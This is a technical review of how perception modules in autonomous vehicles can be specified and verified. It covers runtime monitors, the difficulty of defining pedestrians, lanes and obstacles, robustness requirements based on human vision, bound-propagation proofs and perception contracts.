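The first test used a simple simulated car moving among marked regions, with the simulator's state as ground truth. For single predicates and simple combinations, F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, and the monitor agreed with the ground-truth monitor in more than 96% of frames. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when a predicate is rarely true. For the predicate "the car has reached the goal", precision was 0.87, recall 0.83 and agreement 98.6%, which together imply that the predicate was true in about 5% of frames. A monitor that always output "false" would therefore have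 agreed about 95% of the time. Conformal prediction raised recall for this predicate to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. For the region around an obstacle, however, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

The average F1 score was 0.82 on three simulated tasks with robot arms, ranging from 0.59 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for picking up and placing an object. It was 0.81 on five recordings of real robot arms, with 94% agreement. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL scored 0.39 with 57% agreement, but it was a small 2024 model with two billion parameters.

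None of these experiments used road scenes, where the method would probably have more trouble. A pedestrian 40 m away fills a small part of the image, so pictures of the same street with and without her may have closer embeddings than pictures of her in sun and rain. The logic also has no variables for objects, so a formula cannot state a requirement for every pedestrian. The paper notes that monitoring gets worse when the encoder does not separate the relevant situations well. The image-based STL monitor that Hoxha and colleagues trained needs no reference images. It predicts values for a fixed list of predicates, so without retraining it can evaluate any formula that uses only those predicates and the supported part of the logic. They also tested it on Waymo data.

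### Checking one model with another

| Source of the truth value | What it assumes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene graph | A simulator or another program builds a correct graph | A missing object or a wrong lane changes the verdict without warning |
| Vision-language model | The model answers from the image and can judge distances | It misjudges distances near a threshold, or favors "yes" whatever the image shows |
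| Distance to reference images | Images with the same meaning have nearby embeddings | Different situations that look alike get the same value |

One reply to the circularity objection is that a monitor can use a different model from the one under test. This reply depends on the two models rarely making the same mistake. The second model's miss rate on the first model's failures therefore matters more than its overall miss rate, and can be much higher. Suppose that each model misses 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time. If the second model misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, both miss the same pedestrian 2.5% of the time, ten times as often.

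There are good reasons to expect a higher rate. If two models use the same camera, glare and darkness affect the input to both. Many models also share components. For example, LLaVA 1.5 and SpaceLLaVA, a version trained further on spatial questions, both use the CLIP image encoder. Models may also share training data. Toledo and colleagues trained their monitor on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo images, which developers of driving software also use.

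When they asked six yes/no questions about each box, LLaVA 1.5, SpaceLLaVA and PaliGemma got the same F1 scores as each other on all three datasets: 0.50 on KITTI, 0.57 on Waymo and 0.61 on nuScenes. Two of the six correct answers are "yes" for each object, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of exactly 0.50. Most likely, all three models answered "yes" to nearly everything. PaliGemma has a different image encoder and a different language model from the other two, so using different components did not prevent the error. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) also found biases toward "yes" or "no" across six open models, and found that the models made confident driving decisions when they received no image.

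A second model can still be useful even if it isn't independent of the perception module. When it detects a pedestrian and the module does not, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer can check the frame. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence. We can't tell how much weaker from the monitors' 27 out of 34, because the study compared the monitors only with labels and did not run a separate perception module on the same recordings. Measuring this would require labeled recordings in which the module failed and a count of how many of those failures the second model repeated.

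## Whether a pedestrian, a lane or an obstacle can be formally defined

A simulator, a labeler or a second model can supply a truth value for "pedestrian" only after someone has decided what counts as one. Several researchers doubt that anyone can write this decision down completely. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, argued that driver assistance systems have to interpret what other road users are doing, and that their models for this will never be complete enough to prevent misbehavior in every situation, however good the sensors become. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked how one would specify pedestrian recognition, and cited evidence that rules capture such categories only partly, so examples have to supply the rest.

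### The argument against a complete specification

Put together, these doubts form an argument in three steps:

1. To call a detector correct, engineers need a definition that decides, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian.
2. Nobody has such a definition in terms of pixels. Only a person looking at the image, or another trained classifier, can decide.
3. Engineers can therefore check a detector on a sample of labeled images, but they cannot specify its correct output for all the others.

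Checking whether an image has been classified correctly is no easier than classifying it. Many other programs produce answers that are easier to check. For example, anyone can see that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how to write a sorting program. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) observes that a method for finding every pedestrian in any image without mistakes would already solve the detector's problem. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) adds that engineers use machine learning because they cannot specify clear requirements, and it takes human performance as its baseline instead.

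A large training set does not replace a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite and may not represent the inputs a vehicle will encounter.

### Taking the truth from a simulator

CAMUS avoids the need to define pedestrians in terms of pixels by starting from the scene instead of the image. Let *s* be a simulator's configuration, which lists the road, the weather, and the number and positions of pedestrians. The simulator *g* turns *s* into an image g(s), and the perception module *p* tries to recover the configuration from that image. The requirement is

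for all s: ‖ s − p(g(s)) ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerated error. An engineer can leave out irrelevant parameters and require only the number and positions of pedestrians. Nobody has to describe what a pedestrian looks like, because *s* already records where the pedestrians are.

The formula is too strict because different scenes can produce the same image. Suppose a van completely hides a pedestrian who stands 20 m away in one scene and 30 m away in another. The module receives the same image both times, so it outputs the same position. That output can be within ε of both true positions only if ε is at least 5 m. An engineer therefore has to exempt hidden pedestrians and decide how much of a person must be visible before the requirement applies.

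In the 2020 version of the paper, Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested the idea on tiny black-and-white images. A white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to output a command to change direction whenever one lay in the bottom half. A tool translated the network into a logical formula, and a solver searched for an image in which the network missed an obstacle. Showing that no such image exists proves that the network meets the requirement.

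| Image size (pixels) | Training images | Possible images | Time for the fastest solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 461 | 512 | 0.04 s |
| 5 × 5 | 500 | 2,672 | 30.2 s |
| 7 × 7 | 500 | 19,650 | 434 s |

Three other solvers failed to finish the largest case within an hour. The count of 19,650 equals the number of 7 × 7 images with at most three white pixels, and a program could run the network on all of them in far less than 434 seconds. However, the paper describes the solver's input constraint as allowing any combination of black and white pixels, which would be about 563 trillion images. If the proof covers all of those, testing every image instead would be impractical.

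Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that "a white pixel in the bottom half" is already a complete definition over pixels. The experiment shows that a solver can prove a perception property once such a definition exists. For pedestrians, the solver would also need a description of how the simulator draws them, which the paper leaves to future work. Even a successful proof would cover only pedestrians as that simulator draws them. Photographs are not generated from a configuration *s*, so the ground truth for real images has to come from labels again.

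### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki accept that a complete definition may be impossible, but argue that engineers can still specify part of the concept. For a classifier *F* that answers "yes" or "no" to an image *I*, they define two kinds of condition:

- A sufficient condition forces a "yes": if *I* satisfies it, then F(I) = yes. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing.
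- A necessary condition limits when the answer may be "yes": if F(I) = yes, then *I* satisfies it. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall.

An object that meets the necessary condition for being a pedestrian but not the sufficient one remains undecided. Necessary conditions, such as size limits or a rule that pedestrians must touch the ground, can expose false reports but not missed people, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian cannot violate them. Only a sufficient condition can expose a person the detector has never reported, because it requires the detector to report everyone who meets it. Continuity rules, like the persistence rules for tracked objects, can expose a missed person only after a first detection.

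The sufficient condition is harder to check because it defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which also lack complete definitions over pixels. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a representation closer to the image, such as a wire-frame body that a program can fit to the pixels. But the system they cite for this learns partly from examples, so it is still a trained classifier, though one that people can inspect more easily.

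The conditions also have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki say they hold only "with high likelihood". They propose falling back on the height limit when a detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, so that the vehicle treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This is cautious, but it would be unworkable as a rule for every object on the street.

Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, derive partial specifications automatically. They collected words that often appear near "pedestrian" in Google Books and kept 135 terms with similar usage, from which they derived, for example, that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair. Word association is imprecise, since "motorist" also passed the filter and scored higher than "handicapped". They also used a trained object detector to extract attributes from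 images. They use the results to find gaps in training data, not to judge a detector's output, and report that filling those gaps improved accuracy more than brute-force training. Irrelevant terms do little harm in this use because they only waste some effort.

### Five hard cases

Applying Salay and Czarnecki's two example conditions to difficult cases shows how much they leave open.

| Case | Standing, with all body parts visible | Under 8 feet | Result |
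| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | no | yes | undecided |
| Person pushing a bicycle | yes, unless the bicycle hides a leg | yes | pedestrian |
| Mannequin in a store window | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Life-size poster of a person | yes, judging by the image | yes | pedestrian |
| Child half hidden by a parked car | no | yes | undecided |

The conditions do not determine the answer for two people whom the vehicle must not hit, and they require a "yes" for two objects that are not people. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest a contextual rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a store window. This rule correctly excludes the mannequin but contradicts the sufficient condition, which requires a "yes" for the same image, so an engineer has to write the exception into that condition. Depth measurements can distinguish a flat poster from a person, but they cannot do this for a mannequin.

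A dictionary definition has different gaps. Barzamini and colleagues note that WordNet, a database of English words, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". This definition includes the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe but excludes the wheelchair user. It doesn't specify whether a module should report the woman and her bicycle as one object or two.

The half-hidden child is clearly a person, but it is harder to specify how visible she must be for a detection requirement to apply. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement, which engineers still have to refine with distances, levels of occlusion and a tolerable number of consecutive errors. Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives possible limits of 50 to 250 cm for height, 3 to 50 m for distance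 and less than 50% for the share of the person concealed. Such limits make a requirement checkable, but they can exclude people who should be detected. If "height" means height above the road, the lower limit excludes someone lying in the street.

### Labeling rules as working definitions

In practice, dataset designers settle these questions when they write the list of classes, and a detector trained and scored on the dataset inherits their answers. For example, nuScenes divides people into several categories, and its detection benchmark counts some of them as pedestrians and leaves others out.

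| nuScenes category | Labeled boxes | Counts as a pedestrian in the detection benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 208,240 | yes |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | yes |
| Child | 2,066 | yes |
| Police officer | 727 | yes |
| Stroller | 1,072 | no |
| Wheelchair | 503 | no |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | no |

This settles the question about construction workers that Saeeda and colleagues heard from people who write labeling instructions. It also means a detector could miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score. If an engineer used the benchmark's pedestrian class as ground truth for the running requirement, the formula would never require the module to detect a wheelchair user. The labels exist, so the engineer can fix this by adding the missing categories to the definition. Testing the result is harder, because there are about 414 adult boxes for every wheelchair box.

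Pedestrian benchmarks also exclude people by how they appear in the image. Researchers most commonly score detectors on a "reasonable" subset, selected by how much of each person is visible and the height of their bounding box in pixels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* warns that this can leave out safety-critical pedestrians, such as one standing directly in front of the vehicle.

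Labelers also disagree about visibility. According to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, leading benchmarks define occlusion very differently, usually with two or three broad levels, and labelers choose between the levels quite subjectively. Labels can be inconsistent even within one dataset, as they are in KITTI. If one labeler judges the child to be 45% hidden and another 55%, a requirement with an exact 50% limit covers her under the first label but not the second, so the formula's result depends on who labeled the frame.

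### Lanes

A lane exists because a road authority has decided where vehicles should drive, and the authority can record that decision. In this respect, a lane is easier to define than a pedestrian. A map can store a lane as the area between two curves, and a program can check exactly whether a point lies inside it. The scenario programs and scene graphs in earlier sections take their lanes from such maps.

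A lane has at least three possible definitions. It can be the area between the painted lines, the area in the official record, or the area that traffic actually uses. On a clear day these usually agree. After snowfall, the painted lines are hidden, and drivers may follow tire tracks that do not match the map. Suppose a lane is 3.5 m wide, a car is 1.9 m wide, and the tracks run 1 m to the left of the lane's center. A centered car has 0.8 m of room on each side, so a car in the tracks extends 0.2 m over the hidden left line. Under a requirement based on the map, this is an error, although leaving the tracks to return to the lane's center could bring the car closer to traffic on its right.

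At roadworks, temporary lines may cross old ones that are still visible, and the temporary lines usually take priority. A detector that accurately reports every painted line then gets the lane wrong, and the map is also wrong until someone updates it. A formal definition can include the priority rule, as long as the module can tell temporary lines from old ones. If a crew has removed the old lines badly and the new ones are incomplete, there may be no single correct lane, and two careful labelers could draw different ones.

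A complete definition of a lane would also not specify how accurately a network finds lanes. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that LaneNet, a lane-detection network, comes without a specification of its errors.

### Obstacles

Salay and Czarnecki suggest that for avoiding collisions, telling objects from non-objects may be enough, and that engineers may be able to specify this task completely. One way to do so is through occupied space:

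an obstacle is in the path if Occupied ∩ Swept ≠ ∅

Here, Occupied is the set of points filled by solid matter more than, say, 10 cm above the road surface, and Swept is the space the vehicle's body is about to pass through. The definition does not mention legs or wheels, and a simulator can evaluate it exactly. It also handles all five hard cases. The wheelchair user, the person with the bicycle and the half-hidden child are obstacles whenever they are in the way. The poster on a wall and the mannequin behind glass are not obstacles, although a mannequin lying in the road would be one.

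The occupied-space definition does not account for what happens on impact. A granite block 30 cm on each side weighs about 70 kg, while a plastic bag filling the same space weighs a few grams. Treating both as obstacles means braking hard for bags, which can cause a rear-end collision. Spanfelner and colleagues give "unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented" as an example of a safety goal, and refine it to a rule against braking when no obstacle is detected. Under the occupied-space definition, braking hard for a bag obeys that rule but defeats its purpose. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an airbag that recognized accidents by acceleration, which other events can also produce. An engineer could add mass and stiffness to the definition of an obstacle, but a camera cannot measure either, so the module would have to recognize that the object is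 a bag.

The definition also doesn't cover potholes, which are dangerous because matter is absent. Benchmarks may not test the objects it does cover. nuScenes has 3,016 bounding boxes for debris and 787 for animals, but its detection benchmark excludes both categories.

Avoiding collisions also requires predicting where an obstacle will go, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe even though it was tracking the woman. Salay and Czarnecki note that recognizing a pedestrian lets the planner allow for unpredictable movement and drive more cautiously. Without that class, the planner could assume that any unidentified object might start moving at walking speed, but it would then have to slow down for every trash can at the curb.

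## Requirements on change: image transformations and human performance

Although nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, an engineer can require that a little frost on the lens not change a module's output. Under such a requirement, the module should give the same output for two images if the difference between them should not matter. A program can check this by running the module on both images, and it needs no description of what either one shows.

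### Small changes to every pixel

The best-studied requirement of this kind is perturbation robustness. For a classifier *F*, an image *x* and a limit ε, it is

for all x′: if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one level, independently of its neighbors. Researchers call this property local because it covers only the surroundings of one image.

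Fog changes pixels far more than this, and it changes them together, shifting the whole scene toward the same pale gray. It might raise the pixels of a dark coat from 0.1 to 0.5. An ε of 0.4 would cover that change, but also every combination of unrelated pixel changes up to 0.4, and the classifier would have to ignore them all. At ε = 0.5 the requirement becomes useless, because any image can then turn into the same uniform gray, and only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can satisfy the requirement for all images. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, similarly point out that a set wide enough to include a night image also includes images that no camera could take.

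### Limits taken from human vision

Hu and colleagues replace the pixel limit with one based on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. Hu, Salay and colleagues had already tried this idea on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020).

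The 2022 version measures the visual change between an original image *x* and a changed image x′ as

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an image-quality score that is 1 if the changed image looks as good as the original and close to 0 if almost no visual information is left. Hu and colleagues set Δv to 0 if the change improves the image, or if a second score indicates that people cannot see it. Δv puts frost, blur and brightness on one scale. The software's own settings would not, because the same brightness setting can make a dark image clearer and a bright one harder to read.

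There are two requirements. Let *f* be the network, f\* the true labels, P the original images, and P(t) the images after changes of at most *t*.

- **Correctness-preservation:** m(f, f\*, P(t_c)) ≥ m(f, f\*, P), where *m* is a performance score such as accuracy. The network must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** s(f, P(t_p)) ≥ s(f, P(t₀)), where *s* is the share of images whose label stays the same after the change, and t₀ is a very small change. The network must keep its labels as often over the whole range as it does when the image hardly changes. This check needs no true labels.

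The limits t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 people. Hu and colleagues chose eight transformations using a checklist of hazards for machine vision. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and answered "car" or "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to look for the point where people's accuracy (t_c) or consistency (t_p) dropped.

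| Transformation | Limit for correctness, t_c | Limit for predictions, t_p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Color channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a network's accuracy must therefore not fall while the visual change is at most 0.84, and the network must keep its labels up to a change of 0.91. These limits hold only for similar images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, both frost limits were 0.61. The limits are also less exact than two decimals suggest, since the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness where its table gives 0.87.

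### One image, then thousands

In an example from Hu and colleagues, a brightened photograph of a car has a VIF of 0.493, so its visual change is 0.507. The image belongs in the test because this is below 0.87. The program runs the network on the original and brightened images. For the first requirement, it compares the network's label for the brightened image with the true label. For the second, it compares that label with the one the network gave the original. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, still recognized the car.

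The network failed on the blurred version, whose visual change of 0.985 is just above both limits for blur. The error therefore does not count against it, even though Hu and colleagues write that people have no trouble recognizing the car.

Both requirements compare averages over sets of images, so a single image cannot show whether a model meets them. In a small example with three originals and six brightened copies, ResNet50 classified one original and two copies correctly. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it met correctness-preservation. It kept its original label on all three of the least changed copies (100%) but on only five of the six copies overall (83%), so it violated prediction-preservation.

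The full check draws 200 batches of 50 images. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes with 95% confidence only if the estimated drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. The sum here is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45, so ResNet50 fails.

None of the 13 classifiers passed with 95% confidence. The six trained on ordinary photographs lost 0.1 to 0.5 points of accuracy, while the seven trained on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8.0. The check also changed some rankings. For example, one network ranked first of seven on an existing benchmark for JPEG compression but fifth on correctness-preservation.

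Under the rule for passing, a network whose accuracy did not change at all would pass at most about one time in twenty, because random variation would usually leave the upper limit above zero. To pass reliably, a network has to do better on damaged images than on clean ones. Allowing a drop of, say, 1.5 points would fix this, and ResNet50 would then pass the noise requirement. We can therefore conclude little about the six photograph classifiers from the result "none of 13", but a loss of 8 points is a real weakness.

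### Detectors and newer networks

A detector has to find an object as well as name it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split detection into these two tasks, using the fact that

precision of detection = precision of localization × precision of classification for located objects

Localization and classification each have their own requirement, and if neither factor falls, their product cannot fall. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to DecompoVision, proves this for visual changes up to the smaller of the two tasks' limits. However, the product can rise even when one factor falls. If localization falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while classification rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.765, and the detector passes as a whole although it has become worse at finding objects.

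Separating the localization and classification requirements can help engineers choose a detector. Two networks that detect people had the same average precision, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first satisfied the localization requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classification requirement to 0.84, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second network is the better choice if any box counts as a detection in the running requirement, but the first may be better if the class has to be right. According to *Human Experiment*, another part of the supplement, the human data for detection cover only frost and brightness.

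*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 classifiers with 7,718 people, using 14 kinds of image damage and 16 classes. It dropped the fixed limit and averaged performance over all visual changes from 0 to 1. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, three networks matched or exceeded human consistency and were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

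Their results also support Hu and colleagues' suggestion that suitable training would close part of the gap. A standard ResNet50's average accuracy under one type of blur rose from 47% to 65% after the network was retrained on about 12,000 images.

### Proving a property for a whole range

All these tests use samples, whereas network verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. One common method, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and computes bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the output bounds lie within the required limits, the property holds for the whole set.

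Suppose *s* is the strength of a fog effect, from 0 to 1, and a tiny network changes the steering by y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5). The requirement is that *y* stay between −0.8 and 0.8. Over the full range of *s*, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1. This proves nothing, because 1 is over the limit. But that bound combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together. Splitting the range gives tighter bounds:

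| *s* | h₁ | h₂ | *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The upper bound on *y* is now 0.75, which proves the requirement for every strength, tested or not. The true maximum is 0.5. Such bounds can be wider than the true range but always contain it, so a failed proof does not mean that the network violates the requirement. CROWN, a widely used version of the method, bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which captures how h₁ and h₂ rise together.

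Verification takes more computation as the network grows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current test problems. One set requires robustness at ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10 images. Its two networks are vision transformers, a standard modern design, but they have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of undamaged images correctly. Another set avoids the problem with pixel limits by attaching an image generator to the network. The generator draws a car at a given distance, and the network's estimate must be close to that distance. The verifier has to cover ranges of five numbers (the distance and four that control the surroundings) instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof holds only for images that the generator can draw.

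The language for stating these problems has also improved. A requirement on all pairs of similar images compares two runs of the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticized the standard language, VNN-LIB, because it could refer to only one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks and several runs of the same one, and every problem in the competition's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

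Verifying a detector is harder because its output has more parts. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes a way to prove that the predicted box around an airport runway still overlaps the correct box enough after small changes to the image. It handles one object per image and leaves common detectors such as YOLO to future work. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models.

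### Steering between tested conditions

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to four small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They captured pairs of images from the same positions, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

This reduces the set of images at each position to a single line, which CROWN can cover in 16 pieces. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Two drove on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network was trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions.

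The safety limit comes from the lane width, which leaves the car 0.67 m of room on each side. At speed *v*, a steering error Δδ that lasts for *T* seconds moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by about v²T²Δδ / 2L. At 20 mph with *T* = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car the full 0.67 m. The verifier had to prove that the average change in steering over a lap stayed below 0.84 degrees, even if the strength *s* differed at every position. The arterial road had 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths would take 10¹³³ tests, while the proof took a few minutes.

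| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, trained in clear weather | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, trained in clear weather | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, trained in all conditions | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

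The car stayed in its lane in all five cases with a proof. Ghalan and colleagues chose *T* based on when the car left its lane on the highway, so the agreement on the highway is not fully independent evidence, though the highway verdicts hold for a range of values of *T*. In the two cases where the car drove well without a proof, the verifier found patterns of varying strength that would exceed the limit, but a real drive is unlikely to produce those exact patterns.

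The proofs limit how far the steering moves from the network's own steering in clear weather, which may already be off, so they don't show that the car stays in its lane. In the proved low-sun case on the arterial road, the car used all 0.67 m available to it. An average over a lap can also hide a dangerous stretch, because a drift to the left on one bend can cancel a drift to the right on another.

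For the arterial network trained in clear weather, the average steering change was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. For low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A check at full strength alone would therefore have missed both violations. Ghalan and colleagues say these violations explain why the car left the lane, but they drove it only at full strength, where the computed average was within the limit. A more likely explanation is that the check used an average, or that a drifting car's camera records different images from the ones they checked. They plan to drive at the intermediate strengths in later work.

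### Which changes to cover

Each of these methods starts from a chosen list of changes. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) proposes a systematic way to write that list for a car's camera. Experts collect the factors that degrade the image, such as a misaligned lens, dirt, vibration or low light, and give each a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". They then list every combination of states as a row in a table and remove the impossible ones. Each remaining row becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. For example, when the vehicle is 50 m from a crossing, the module must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in row 1.

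This lets an engineer see which rows have no test, but it also produces many rows. The five groups of factors have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, which gives about 81 million in total if every combination in one group can occur with every combination in the others. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important combinations to future work, and they have not yet tried the method on a perception module.

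The states also need careful definition. In one of their examples, a lens scratch counts as "high" if it impairs object detection. The condition then depends on the detector under test, and a requirement to detect pedestrians reliably through such a scratch would contradict itself. A few coarse states can also miss the most important range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that a drone detector lost most of its reliability between light and moderate fog, so someone testing only in clear air and heavy fog would misjudge where it fails.

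### Wrong labels, artificial fog and the human standard

A network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies perturbation robustness and prediction-preservation because its answer never changes. It also satisfies correctness-preservation, since it is just as accurate on frosted images as on clear ones. Requirements on change therefore need a separate requirement on accuracy on the original images, which brings back the need for labels. Without that requirement, a network whose accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99.1% can fail while a network that stays at 60% passes.

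Artificial weather may also affect a network differently from real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured how closely the networks' scores on artificially damaged images correlate with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

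| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (0.349²), and scores in artificial frost predict them better. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a good stand-in on average, which is useful for comparing networks, but a requirement about fog needs the artificial fog to be accurate. Visual resemblance is not enough, because Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog that closely reproduced their simulator's images, and their network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. Real conditions can also combine several kinds of damage, as in a flood at night, but *AegisBench* (2026), a test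 of detectors that search for people from the air, applies only one kind at a time.

An image-quality score can be a poor guide to how hard an image is for a network. In *FogDrive* (2026), three defogging programs ranked differently by image quality than by how well a detector worked on their output. This suggests that two images with the same visual change may differ greatly in difficulty for a detector. It does not refute Hu and colleagues' method, because the study used scores other than VIF and Hu and colleagues check their scale against people. VIF also cannot measure changes in geometry, such as a tilted camera.

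Human performance can be too strict or too lenient a standard. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem too hard for networks to match. On the other hand, their participants had only 0.2 seconds to look at a still image, whereas a driver can watch a moving scene for longer. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because they mark the point at which a drop in human performance becomes statistically detectable. With more participants, a smaller drop would be detectable, so the limits would probably be lower and the requirement easier to meet.

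A person's inability to see something is also no reason to excuse a vehicle from detecting it. People see poorly in the dark, but lidar supplies its own light, and radar detected the woman in Tempe at night.

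## Perception contracts: how much error the controller can tolerate

Engineers can also derive the limit on perception errors from a safety requirement for the vehicle, such as staying in the lane. "You don't need perfect perception," the roboticist Luca Carlone says in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Engineers work out which wrong estimates the controller (the software that steers and brakes) could act on without violating the requirement, and the perception module may make only those errors.

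Researchers at the University of Illinois set out the idea in a preprint, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), and developed it in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022).

### Conformance and correctness

Let *x* be the true state, such as the car's position in its lane, and let *w* be the environment, such as the light and the weather. The perception module produces the estimate h(x, w). The controller *g* turns an estimate *y* into a command, and the vehicle then moves to the state f(x, g(y)). Let *R* be a set of safe states that the vehicle must not leave. A perception contract *M* gives, for each true state *x*, the set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

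- **Conformance:** for every *x* in *R* and every environment *w* that the contract covers, h(x, w) is in M(x). The module produces only acceptable estimates.
- **Correctness:** for every *x* in *R* and every *y* in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in *R*. Acting on any acceptable estimate keeps the vehicle safe.

If conformance and correctness both hold and the vehicle starts in *R*, it never leaves *R*. Conformance makes the current estimate acceptable, correctness puts the next state in *R*, and the same argument then applies to that state.

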